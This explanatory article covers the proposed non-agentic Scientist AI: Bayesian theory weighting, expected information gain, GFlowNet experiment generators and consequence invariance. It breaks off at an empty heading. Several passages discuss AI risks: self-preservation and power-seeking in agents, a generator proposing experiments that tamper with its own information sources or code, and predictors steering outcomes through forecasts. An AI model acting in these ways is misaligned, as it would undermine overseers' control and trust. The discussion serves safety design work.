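# Human-Run Experiments for a Non-Agentic Scientist AI

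## What is a non-agentic scientist AI, and what is left to humans?

A Scientist AI is a proposed kind of AI that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, set out the design with twelve co-authors in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They offered it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own in pursuit of goals. They worry that nobody knows how to set an agent's goals reliably, and that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to preserve itself and gather power. They think a system without goals could still deliver much of what people want from advanced AI, including faster science. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a Scientist AI.

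Science needs experiments as well as predictions, and an experiment is an action. In this proposal, the AI suggests experiments and humans carry them out.

The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions is older than LawZero. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote about it as "oracle AI" in a 2012 paper, which Bengio and his colleagues cite as a precedent. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", software that works out options and displays them, as a route planner does, and leaves the user to act. The main difference between the older work and the newer proposal is how they seek safety. Work on oracles has tended to start with a finished superintelligence and ask how to contain it, while Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to train the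 system so that it is very unlikely to form preferences.

### Theories, and answers drawn from them

The 2025 design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model takes in observations and generates theories that could account for them. A theory here is a causal model: a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, together with an account of which ones bring about which others. Each theory $T$ gets a weight in the light of the data $D$:

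$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid T)\; 2^{-\ell(T)}$$

The term $P(D \mid T)$ is the likelihood, which is how probable the data would be if the theory were true. The other term is the prior, which halves with each extra bit in $\ell(T)$, the number of bits needed to write the theory down. A theory 10 bits longer than its rival therefore starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The *posterior over theories* is the product of the two terms, scaled to add up to one across all theories.

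The inference machine takes a question, its context and a candidate answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. It calculates this by averaging over the theories according to their weights. Suppose two theories of a drug fit the evidence equally well, and the drug damages the liver in 60% of patients under one theory and in none under the other. The machine should return 30%. A system that had settled on a single theory would return 60% or zero, and Bengio and colleagues consider such overconfidence a hazard in itself.

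Nobody can average over every possible theory, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate the average, using examples that the world model generates. The researchers compare this to the board game Go. Its rules fit on a page of code and no computer can play it perfectly, but the program AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from those rules. The researchers infer that we need only enough information from the real world to pin down the theories, and that computation can do the rest. They suggest that a relatively small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle be enough to determine the laws of physics.

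That inference matters when people run the experiments, because their slowness is less of a problem if few experiments are needed. It is also one of the less tested parts of the plan. The authors acknowledge that this kind of learning has worked best in games and simulators, where programmers supply the rules, and less well where the system must discover them. They also note that researchers have so far tried the methods for sampling theories only on short theories in particular domains.

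The 2026 paper calls the component that returns probabilities the *Predictor*. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes intermediate statements, which help in the way a proof sketch helps a reader judge a conjecture. Both are surrounded by the *scaffold*, explicit and auditable code that determines when to call the Predictor and what to release.

### Three components of agency

Whether such a system is an agent depends on what agency consists of. Bengio and his co-authors name three components, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

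*Affordances* are the means of acting. A person with locked-in syndrome can be very intelligent but have none. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. On this account, a classifier that only learns to match its data is not goal-directed, though it would acquire a preference if its makers gave one class double weight. *Intelligence* covers acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it.

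The design pursues intelligence but limits affordances and goal-directedness. The system's affordances are limited because it outputs only probabilities, and each consistent question has a single correct probability, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effects. The design is meant to eliminate goal-directedness entirely. Training compares the system with a fixed body of data and never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world, a rule LawZero calls *consequence invariance*. The system also keeps no memory between questions, and the authors think a goal needs some lasting state to persist. They believe removing any one of the three components would be enough to prevent most kinds of loss of control, and they limit two for redundancy.

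In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) suggested measuring agency by the number of bits needed to single out the behaviour that reliably achieves a goal. If roughly one move in a hundred is good at each turn of a Go game, and a win takes about a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$, which corresponds to about 664 bits. The laws of physics have zero agency by this measure, since they yield predictions but favour no outcome.

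A non-agentic scientist AI still has a small ability to affect the world, because people read its answers and act on them. A user can also build an agent out of this non-agentic system by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and feeding back what happened. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility and propose guardrails against it, which block an output when the estimated risk of harm is too high.

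Some readers doubt that even the component is non-agentic. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one argued that a sufficiently powerful generator of theories would probably come to theorise about itself, and that something equivalent to a lasting goal could arise wherever its world model failed to match reality. The paper accepts that agency might emerge in unexpected ways and lists the question as continuing research.

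### Watching and intervening

A system with few ways to act can still observe, or at least read what others have observed. A small example makes it easiest to see what the system loses.

Suppose someone looks out of the window every morning and writes down whether the lawn and the paving beside it are wet. They are always both wet or both dry. Three theories could explain this. Rain may fall on both. A sprinkler may run on some nights, with the water draining from the lawn onto the paving. Or a neighbour may hose the paving at night, with the water draining onto the lawn. Watching for more mornings will not show which theory is right, because all three fit the diary equally well.

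Now the person empties a watering can over the lawn on a dry night, with the sprinkler and hose off. This is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes.

| Theory | The diary | Wet only the lawn | Wet only the paving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain falls on both | lawn and paving match | paving stays dry | lawn stays dry |
| Water drains from lawn to paving | lawn and paving match | paving gets wet | lawn stays dry |
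| Water drains from paving to lawn | lawn and paving match | paving stays dry | lawn gets wet |

Statisticians write the difference as one between $P(\text{paving wet} \mid \text{lawn wet})$ and $P(\text{paving wet} \mid do(\text{lawn wet}))$, where $do$ marks a value that somebody has imposed. The first is 1 under every theory. On that dry night, the second is 1 if water drains from the lawn to the paving and 0 otherwise.

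The formula for the posterior shows why more observation doesn't help distinguish the three theories. Suppose each drainage theory takes three more bits to state than the rain theory. Each then starts with an eighth of the rain theory's weight, so the rain theory has probability 0.8 and the two drainage theories have 0.1 each. Every new diary entry multiplies all three weights by the same likelihood, so the probabilities are the same after a thousand mornings. The preference for rain comes entirely from the prior.

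*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on LessWrong, rests much of its case on the difficulty of inferring causes from correlations. A correlation may reflect a cause, a reversed cause, a common cause or a bias in which cases people recorded, and the post concludes that nobody can deduce the correct causal model "without causal assumptions or taking actions". A Scientist AI does have causal assumptions, in the form of its prior. If it observed wet grass, these would let it bet sensibly on rain, but they would not let it find out that a neighbour had used a hose.

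### The research cycle

Bengio and his co-authors treat research as a cycle. The Scientist AI starts with data, forms several competing theories, and gives each a weight. It then proposes experiments that would distinguish between the theories. Somebody runs them, the new observations join the data, and the cycle repeats. The proposals come from an *experiment generator*, a neural network trained to favour experiments with high expected information gain, which is the average amount by which an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories.

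In the lawn example, the generator might propose wetting only the grass on a dry night. If a person does this and the paving stays dry, the theory that water drains from the lawn to the paving is ruled out, and the remaining weights rescale to about 0.89 for rain and 0.11 for the hose. The generator would next propose wetting only the paving. If the lawn stays dry, rain is the only one of the three theories left. Real theories rarely make such clean predictions, so a real experiment would shift the weights without reducing any to zero.

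Under the proposal, humans can "perform or simulate the sampled experiments". A simulation differs from a real experiment because it returns whatever the theory inside the simulator implies. If the watering can is simulated with the rain theory, the paving stays dry, and with the drainage theory it gets wet, but neither result is evidence about which theory is true of the actual garden. Simulation does help when the theory is not in dispute but its consequences are hard to work out, as when well-established physics governs a molecule too complicated to calculate by hand. When the theories themselves are in question, somebody has to perform the experiment.

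### Choosing, carrying out and recording

"Humans run the experiments" covers at least three jobs, and the proposal treats them differently.

**Choosing.** Software does much of the choosing. The generator samples candidate experiments, and a Scientist AI acting as a guardrail is meant to screen out dangerous or unethical ones before anyone runs them. The 2025 paper does not specify whether people then pick among the remaining candidates, reorder them or simply run them as they arrive. People can veto any experiment by not running it, but that gives them less control than drawing up the list would.

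**Carrying out.** People run the experiment because the AI is designed without the ability to act. This is the only stage of the cycle when anyone deliberately sets a variable in the world, for example by tipping a watering can.

**Recording.** Whoever records a result also settles how far the system should trust it. LawZero wants to rewrite all training data to distinguish facts from claims. "The paving stayed dry" is a fact; "the resident reported on 3 June that the paving stayed dry" is a claim, with its source and date attached. Bengio and colleagues reserve the factual form for direct measurements, executed computations, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. Most ordinary sources count as claims, and in his talk Bengio included even the claims in scientific papers. The system would then treat the truth of a report as one possible cause of the report,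 alongside others such as error or an intention to mislead. If someone carelessly entered a report as a fact, the system would not consider that it might be mistaken. The safety argument in the 2026 paper also requires that nobody, including the people who keep the records, has curated the observations adversarially.

People and machines can divide these jobs. A robot can tip the can while a person decides when, and a sensor can record the moisture in the diary. In a *human-run loop*, AI proposes the experiments, and people choose among them and carry them out. In the 2025 paper's cycle, people carry out the experiments, but the paper doesn't specify who chooses them. In a *closed loop*, by contrast, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the results return to the software with no human step. Many arrangements between these two keep a person in one job and automate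 the others.

### How far the work has got

As Bengio describes it, the model now under development takes no part in the cycle. In his 2025 talk, he compared it to "a theoretical scientist not an experimental scientist", one who tries to understand the data and plans no experiments, though he added that they could use it to plan experiments later. This role is narrower than the one in the February 2025 paper, which devotes a section to the experiment generator and presents it as a reason why scientific discovery does not need agents that learn by pursuing rewards. The two accounts are compatible if the theorist comes first and the generator is built on top of it, but LawZero has put off the part of the design that would direct human experimenters.

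LawZero has published nothing that shows a Scientist AI going through the cycle, with people running the experiments it proposed and the results changing its theories. The July 2026 paper is a mathematical argument about the Predictor. It states what the rewriting of data into facts and claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026), which announced the paper, proposed tests of the argument's assumptions and said LawZero expected the system to help with scientific research. Later that month the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate "core components" of the system. On 16 September, when Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, the LawZero (2026) release still described a Scientist AI that "is being developed" and "is expected to"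 accelerate scientific breakthroughs.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (10 November 2026), the newest account of the schedule, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It plans to use the Scientist AI first as a guardrail that estimates whether the actions of other companies' AI systems would cause harm and blocks those that look too risky.

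## How can a predictor choose experiments without pursuing a goal?

A predictor can rank experiments by estimating what would happen in each one if a given theory were true, and what would happen if a rival theory were true. Running an experiment helps to separate the theories only if the two estimates differ. Making these estimates is still forecasting, and the predictor gains nothing if somebody runs the experiment. Bengio and colleagues turn the comparison into a score and use it to train the experiment generator.

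### Expected information gain

The score uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty. If an event's possible results have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, its entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is 0.469 bits if the coin lands heads nine times in ten, and 0 if it has two heads.

The expected information gain of an experiment $x$ is

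$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) \;=\; H\big[P(y \mid x, D)\big] \;-\; \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, H\big[P(y \mid T, x)\big]$$

$D$ is the data so far and $y$ is the outcome. $P(y \mid x, D)$ is the system's prediction of the outcome, averaged over all the theories with posterior weights $P(T \mid D)$. Its entropy measures how unsure the system is about what will happen. $P(y \mid T, x)$ is the prediction of a single theory $T$, and its entropy is the noise that would remain even if $T$ were known to be correct. The sum averages that noise over the theories with the same weights. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which theory is right. Because mutual information is symmetric, this difference also equals the average drop in entropy over the theories once the outcome is known.

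*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) shows why the noise term matters, using the game of 20 Questions, where a player has to identify a person the opponent has in mind. Suppose the player already knows that the person is male and was born in the twentieth century. In the paper's illustrative figures, "Is this person European?" has an uncertain answer (0.97 bits), but someone who knew the person's identity could answer it fairly confidently (0.17 bits on average), so the question scores the difference, 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an answer almost as uncertain (0.89 bits), but it would stay uncertain even if the player knew who the person was (0.88 bits), so it scores only 0.01. Without the noise term, the two questions would score about equally.

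### Two coins and three theories

Two electronic coins, X and Y, flip once a minute. Each lands heads half the time, and they agree on 90% of flips. Three theories fit. X may cause Y, which copies it 90% of the time. Y may cause X in the same way. Or both may copy a hidden third coin, each about 94.7% of the time, which also produces 90% agreement. If the theories are equally likely, the uncertainty about them is $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits, which is the most any experiment can reveal about which one is true.

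Further watching yields no information about which theory is right, because every theory predicts heads-heads with probability 0.45, tails-tails with 0.45, and each of the two mismatches with 0.05. That prediction has an entropy of 1.469 bits. The average of the theories' predictions is the same, so its entropy is also 1.469 bits and the score is $1.469 - 1.469 = 0$.

Now suppose somebody fixes X at heads and lets Y flip. If X causes Y, then Y lands heads with probability 0.9. Under the other two theories, X has no influence on Y, so the probability is 0.5. The overall prediction is

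$$P(\text{Y heads}) = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.633$$

which has an entropy of 0.948 bits. The average noise is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.469 + 1 + 1) = 0.823$ bits. One trial is therefore worth $0.948 - 0.823 = 0.125$ bits.

That gain is small because a single flip of Y is mostly noise. Repeating the trial helps, with diminishing returns, and ten trials yield about 0.69 bits. But any number of trials can only show whether X causes Y, because the other two theories make identical predictions when X is fixed. With probability 2/3, those two theories remain tied, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Setting X can therefore yield at most $1.585 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 0.918$ bits.

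Setting Y as well distinguishes between the two remaining explanations. This second experiment is needed only in the 2/3 of cases where X turned out not to cause Y. It can yield up to 1 bit in those cases, so the expected total approaches $0.918 + 0.667 = 1.585$ bits.

| Experiment | What it can settle | One trial | Many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch both coins | nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Set X, watch Y | whether X causes Y | 0.125 bits | up to 0.918 bits |
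| Set Y, watch X | whether Y causes X | 0.125 bits | up to 0.918 bits |
| Set X many times, then Y | which of the three theories holds | – | up to 1.585 bits |

The scores change as results arrive. Suppose somebody sets X to heads once and Y lands heads. The probability that X causes Y rises from 0.333 to 0.474, and the probability of each other theory falls to 0.263. Setting X again now scores 0.145 bits and setting Y scores 0.108, so the better choice is to keep testing the theory that just became more likely.

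### Training a generator on imagined experiments

The possible experiments on two coins are easy to list, but real experiments are harder. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-wrote, cites an estimate of $10^{60}$ feasible small molecules that a chemist might test as drugs. Scoring even one candidate exactly requires averaging over every theory and every outcome. Bengio and colleagues plan to train neural networks to do both the searching and the scoring.

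The scoring network, or *information gain estimator*, learns from simulated examples. Producing one example takes three draws:

1. Draw a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the current generator, one that sometimes tries options it doesn't yet favour.
2. Draw a theory relevant to that experiment from the posterior over theories.
3. Draw an outcome, on the assumption that the theory is correct and somebody performs the experiment.

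The predictor then supplies two probabilities for that outcome, one given the theory and one averaged over all the theories. The logarithm of their ratio, $\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid T, x)}{P(y \mid x, D)}$, becomes the training target. It is positive when the theory made the outcome less surprising than the system as a whole found it. For the experiment that sets X to heads, there are four kinds of draw:

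| Theory drawn | Y lands | Chance of this draw | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | heads | 0.300 | +0.507 |
| X causes Y | tails | 0.033 | −1.874 |
| Either of the others | heads | 0.333 | −0.341 |
| Either of the others | tails | 0.333 | +0.447 |

No single target equals the right answer, but their average, weighted by probability, is 0.125 bits, the same score as before. Jain and colleagues explain that noisy targets are good enough because a large enough network that learns to minimise squared error converges on the average target. After training, the network can estimate the score of a new experiment in one pass.

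Like the simulated watering can, these draws only show how far the theories disagree, but that is all the score requires.

The estimator then serves as the reward for the generator, which is a *GFlowNet* (generative flow network). A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece. For an experiment on the coins, the pieces might be which coin to set, which side to show, how many trials to run, and a final step that declares the design complete. Training aims to make the chance of ending with a particular object proportional to its reward. One common way to train it is to enforce, along each route from an empty design to a finished one, the balance

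$$Z \prod_{t} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) \;=\; R(x) \prod_{t} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$$

$R(x)$ is the reward of the finished design, $s_t$ is the partial design after step $t$, and $P_F$ gives the probabilities of the building steps. $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible designs. $P_B$ gives the probabilities of undoing each step. The same design can often be assembled in several orders, and without $P_B$, a design would become more likely simply because there were more ways to build it. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the equation's two sides.

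In the coin example, such a generator would at first propose setting X half the time and setting Y half the time, and would never propose more passive observation. After the trial described above, it would propose setting X about 57% of the time ($0.145/(0.145+0.108)$), whereas a system that maximised the score would propose setting X every time.

Sampling this way makes sense when the score is only a stand-in for what scientists care about. Jain and colleagues give the example of a drug molecule chosen for how tightly it binds to a target protein. The best binder may also bind to many other proteins and turn out to be toxic, so a varied list of good binders is safer than a single molecule. People who run the experiments similarly get a range of designs to choose from.

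It is unclear how much variety they would get, because Bengio and colleagues specify only that the probability of sampling an experiment should increase with its information gain. If the designers raised every score to the tenth power before training, the generator would set X about 95% of the time in the example, and would behave much like a maximiser. GFlowNets also frequently get stuck on good options they found early. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) reports this problem and lists scientific discovery as a field where it is particularly damaging.

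### Does the generator have a goal?

A generator that learns from rewards looks rather like the agents the Scientist AI is supposed to replace. Its score comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that Jain and colleagues introduce as modelling "a rational agent that aims to maximize their expected utility". The 2025 paper equates goal-directedness with a preference among outcomes, and the generator favours informative experiments.

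Bengio and colleagues base their argument on where the reward comes from. An agent trained by reinforcement learning acts on an environment, and its reward depends on how the environment responds. Consequence invariance rules out such a reward for the world model and the inference machine. The generator does have a reward, but the other components calculate it from imagined outcomes, so the generator gets no extra reward when a real experiment goes well. Its "actions" are steps in composing a description, and Jain and colleagues note that these steps are part of the sampler's internal computation and do not take place in an external environment.

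This argument seems right about training, and it does separate the generator from an agent that learns by trial and error in the world. But it shows only that the generator's preferences are over descriptions of experiments, which is a weaker conclusion than that it has no preferences. These descriptions are also unusual outputs for a non-agentic system because they are instructions for somebody to carry out, whereas a rain forecast might change what people do but doesn't tell them what to do.

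The 2025 paper acknowledges a related danger. A system that designs real experiments to reduce uncertainty might propose ones that tamper with the sources of its information gain. The paper suggests excluding such tampering from the experiment's scope and having the system reason about a hypothetical world in which its own computations are external. The system then could not propose an experiment that altered its own code. The paper doesn't work this out in detail, and the approach probably depends on someone being able to state what counts as tampering. Watering grass and wetting the moisture sensor both set a variable from outside, so that description alone doesn't distinguish a legitimate experiment from tampering.

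The discussion above covers only a single round. Once people run the experiment and return the result, the system's next proposal depends on the effects of its last one, and the case for calling it non-agentic has to be made again.

### Cost, danger and practical value

Expected information gain measures how much an experiment is expected to teach. It leaves out time and money, so an experiment that takes an afternoon can score the same as one that takes a year. It also leaves out harm, which the design leaves to the guardrail. The score doesn't reflect whether the knowledge is worth having, so one bit about the cause of a disease counts the same as one bit about two electronic coins.

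Designers can change which experiments score highest by changing what the uncertainty is about. Jain and colleagues describe the version used in *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding the best option in a large set with few trials. This score measures only information about which option is best. A chemist could use it to look for the tightest-binding molecule without first settling the physics of binding. Someone has to choose that target, though, which brings a human goal into the calculation.

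Researchers built price into the rule for selecting experiments more than twenty years ago. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King et al., 2004) describes a robot that investigated which genes in baker's yeast carry the instructions for which enzymes. The robot used strains that each lacked one gene. Such a strain grows poorly unless its food supplies what the missing enzyme would have helped to make, so each choice of food tests a hypothesis about the gene.

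The software chose the trial with the lowest expected cost of reaching a single surviving hypothesis. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, give the rule as

$$EC(M) = \min_x \Big[\, C_x + P(x)\, EC(M_x) + \big(1 - P(x)\big)\, EC(M_{\bar{x}}) \,\Big]$$

$M$ is the set of hypotheses not yet ruled out, and $C_x$ is the price of trial $x$. $P(x)$ is the probability of a positive result, $M_x$ contains the hypotheses that would survive it, and $M_{\bar{x}}$ contains those that would survive a negative one. When one hypothesis is left, the remaining cost is zero. Solving this exactly means working through every possible sequence of trials, so the software used an approximation. It estimated the number of remaining trials from the entropy of the hypotheses and multiplied that by the average price of a trial. The rule therefore still accounted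 for information gain, but expressed it as money.

Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists nine compounds that the robot could add to the food, with relative costs from 10 for anthranilate to 9,375 for phosphoenol pyruvate. With eight genes and one or two compounds per trial, there were 360 possible experiments. Running all of them would have taken more than 180 days, but the researchers allowed five rounds, or about ten days. They compared the software's rule for choosing experiments with choosing at random and with always choosing the cheapest remaining trial.

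King and colleagues reported that the rule cut costs 3-fold compared with choosing the cheapest experiment first and 100-fold compared with choosing at random. It was also competitive with people, who were graduate students in computer science and biology according to Sverchkov and Craven. The robot was rediscovering a pathway that biologists already understood, so the correct answer was certain to be among the hypotheses. Even so, for five of the eight genes the best attainable answer was a set of two to four enzymes, because the compounds needed to separate them further were not available. A better selection rule would not have helped, since the materials in a laboratory limit what any choice of experiment can reveal.

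### Tests of selection by information

Biologists have also tested rules based on information alone. In one early method, Ideker and colleagues modeled the genes in a network as on-off switches and chose the experiment whose predicted results split the candidate networks most evenly. Sverchkov and Craven describe the score for each experiment as an entropy. It is the formula above with the noise term equal to zero, because each candidate network predicts a definite result.

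Atias and colleagues later found that a cruder rule performed better than the entropy rule. Their rule is to find two models that both fit the data as well as possible, then run the experiment for which the models' predictions differ most. They compared the two rules on models of human cell signalling with 112 and 121 components, using simulated data and real measurements from cells under 34 and 14 conditions. Maximising the formula one step at a time is a reasonable method, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the right model in the fewest experiments.

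Information gain has also guided new laboratory work. Yeang and colleagues fitted a model of gene regulation in yeast to 273 experiments that each deleted one gene. Much of the model remained ambiguous, and the ambiguous parts fell into 37 separate groups. The researchers ranked possible new deletions by expected information gain, picked a group that three of the ten highest-ranked experiments addressed, and obtained results from the four top-ranked deletions for it. The new data resolved the ambiguity in the whole group, which contained 60 protein-DNA interactions. This is good evidence that high-scoring experiments are informative, but weaker evidence that they are the best choices, since showing that would require comparing them with what a good yeast geneticist would have tried next.

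The most thorough recent test that bears on a Scientist AI comes from language models. Choudhury and colleagues had a model play 20 Questions against a second model that held the answer. At each turn their method, BED-LLM, had the questioning model list possible answers, discard those that conflicted with earlier replies, and propose a set of questions. It then computed each question's expected information gain from the model's own probabilities and asked the highest scorer. They tested six models on three sets of 100 targets, and BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask good questions. These are the success rates for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

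| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model picked the question it judged most informative | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Score without the noise term | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full score, but with unfiltered beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full method (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The second row is the most relevant to the Scientist AI because it isolates how the choice is made. The model did much worse when it chose among the same candidate questions by its own reasoning than when software used its probabilities to calculate which one to ask. Newer models may well judge better unaided, so the size of the gap could have changed.

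The fourth row shows a weakness that computing the information score more accurately wouldn't fix. When the researchers stopped discarding hypotheses that conflicted with earlier replies, performance fell sharply, sometimes below that of direct prompting. The models kept proposing answers that the game had already ruled out, and became overconfident too early. Errors in a model's beliefs carry over into the information score computed from them. A Scientist AI is meant to have a much better posterior than GPT-4o's, but the generator can only be as good as that posterior turns out to be.

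Choudhury and colleagues found that it also matters whether the software measures uncertainty over outcomes, as above, or over theories. The version that measured uncertainty over theories, which in the game are the possible answers, did much worse, solving 70% of the animals with GPT-4o. A model can put sensible probabilities on yes-or-no replies but not on a huge space of hypotheses. This supports Bengio and colleagues' choice of training target, which needs probabilities only for outcomes. It may be less reassuring for experiments whose outcome is a microscope image or the activity of thousands of genes.

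BED-LLM's advantage over direct prompting was smaller on a vaguer task than in the game. The questioner asked a simulated user five multiple-choice questions to learn their taste, then recommended ten films. Across 200 simulated users, BED-LLM's recommendations still earned higher ratings than those from direct prompting.

All these players were language models, the answers were easy to get and mostly reliable, and the questioner had already heard of the targets. At least the last of these conditions doesn't hold when a laboratory investigates something new. Jain and colleagues write that methods for Bayesian experimental design have been hard to scale beyond small problems, which is part of the reason for proposing GFlowNets.

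### When every theory is wrong

The formula averages over the theories the system has. If none of them is right, a high score can be an illusion.

Suppose the two coins are independent and agree half the time, but whoever kept the record wrote down every match and only one mismatch in nine, so the record shows 90% agreement. None of the three theories allows for a biased record. An experimenter sets X many times, records every trial, and finds that Y lands heads half the time, which rules out X causing Y. Setting Y in the same way rules out Y causing X. Only the hidden-coin theory is left, with a probability close to 1. By the formula, the experiments have yielded nearly all of the 1.585 bits available, but the system is now almost certain of a false theory.

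Watching the coins again and recording every flip would expose the mistake. But before anyone has set either coin, the generator would give this experiment a score of exactly zero, because all three theories predict 90% agreement and so no result could favor one over another. If somebody ran it anyway and saw 50 matches in 100 flips, each theory would have given that result a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-24}$. The posterior still wouldn't change, because it only compares the theories with one another, and all three gave the result the same probability.

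Statisticians call this problem *misspecification*. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that the usual justification for expected information gain holds when the assumed model generated the measurements. Otherwise, the score can favour designs that look highly informative but turn out not to be. The paper proposes scoring designs through a game against an imaginary opponent. The experimenter picks a design, the opponent distorts the model in the most damaging way that a fixed limit allows, and the design's score is the information it would still provide. The opponent can concentrate the distortion on the designs that look most informative, so a design that depends on one fragile assumption loses its advantage.

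*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood in belief updates with a loss function that can be less sensitive to errors in the model. In its tests, the method performed about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

These remedies suit models that are slightly off. With the biased record, the correct explanation is missing altogether, and allowing for a modest amount of distortion probably wouldn't fix that. An earlier paper, *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023), comes closer by proposing a separate score that favours experiments that would detect a failure of the model, alongside the usual score for learning efficiently within it. The usual score alone would not favour experiments that check the generator's own assumptions.

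A Scientist AI has some protection that the coin example lacks. Its candidates could in principle include a theory about a careless record-keeper, because it would not be limited to a fixed list of three theories and would treat a diary entry as somebody's claim. A full recount would then score well, because that theory predicts 50% agreement and the others predict 90%. But until the system generates that theory, a person who distrusted the record would have to add the recount to the generator's proposed experiments.

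## Does feeding the results back turn the predictor into an agent?

According to the 2026 paper, feeding the results back probably does not turn the predictor into an agent, provided that the results reach it as evidence and never as a reward. The 2025 paper seems to forbid the research cycle that it itself recommends.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding the system's own outputs and the latest observations into its next query would make it an agent, and in one heading they rule out any "persistent internal or external recurrence". But in the research cycle, each proposal depends on the results of the last one, and a growing record of experiments looks very much like external recurrence.

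### A fixed dataset for each training run

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues deal with this by separating each training run from the next. A run trains the predictor on a fixed dataset, $D_n$, of $n$ records. Nothing that happens after people start using the predictor can enter that dataset, change the training objective or affect which saved copy of the network the developers keep. Later observations can only go into a larger dataset, $D_{n'}$, for a later run, where they count as ordinary records, just like measurements by people who don't know about the predictor.

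In the example of the two electronic coins, the first run trains on flips that people have watched, and the system proposes setting X to heads. A technician does so, and Y lands heads. That observation goes into the dataset for the second run, where it makes the theory that X causes Y more probable. Training rewards neither predictor for the useful suggestion, because the first has already finished training and the second's training score depends only on how closely its probabilities match those the enlarged dataset supports.

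The record is still a kind of memory, so this arrangement doesn't satisfy the 2025 rule. It follows a different rule, which allows information but not reward to be fed back. That rule seems better, because memory can preserve a goal but can't produce one. A laboratory notebook, for example, carries information from one day to the next and affects what its owner does, but nobody thinks it has goals.

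The 2026 paper also allows more in a query. The code around the predictor can fetch documents and add them to a query after software marks their contents as facts or claims. The guardrail can see a history of earlier queries. This saves time, because a laboratory that had to retrain the system after every experiment could wait a long time between steps. But it also comes close to the 2025 paper's recipe for an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system, including the surrounding code, may be agentic even if the predictor is not.

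### What consequence invariance forbids

Consequence invariance applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing which copy to keep. None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers, whether those consequences are actual, predicted or desired. A predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. For example, training may penalise it for misjudging the chance that a drug damages the liver, but not for giving an answer that led somebody to take the drug.

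Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider shuffles of the possible futures that leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Each shuffle pairs every predictor with a counterpart that gives the same answers about the relabelled futures. Training is consequence-invariant if any update to a predictor is exactly as likely as the matching update to its counterpart. Training that favoured one future over an equally likely one would fail this test.

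In their example, a point moves one step left or right along a number line at each turn. If the released forecast gives "right" a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, such as 0.6, the point moves right with that probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the point without making an error.

Swapping left and right is one of the permitted shuffles. If the swap leaves a predictor unchanged, any pull it exerts at one position must come with an equal and opposite pull at the mirror position. The predictor therefore cannot steer the point towards 5, because it would have to forecast "right" with probability 0.75 at both 3 and −3, and the symmetry means that 0.75 at 3 requires 0.25 at −3. It can still steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image. On a ring with a random starting point, no position is special, so the predictor cannot steer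 towards any of them.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the gap at zero. They also note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's language can express, but they do not analyse this. It is therefore unclear how much the formal rule restricts influence over an outcome with no obvious mirror image, such as "this trial succeeds". They require only the training process to be symmetric, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. They leave the exact relationship between the formal rule and the plain one to future work.

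### A bound on dangerous predictors

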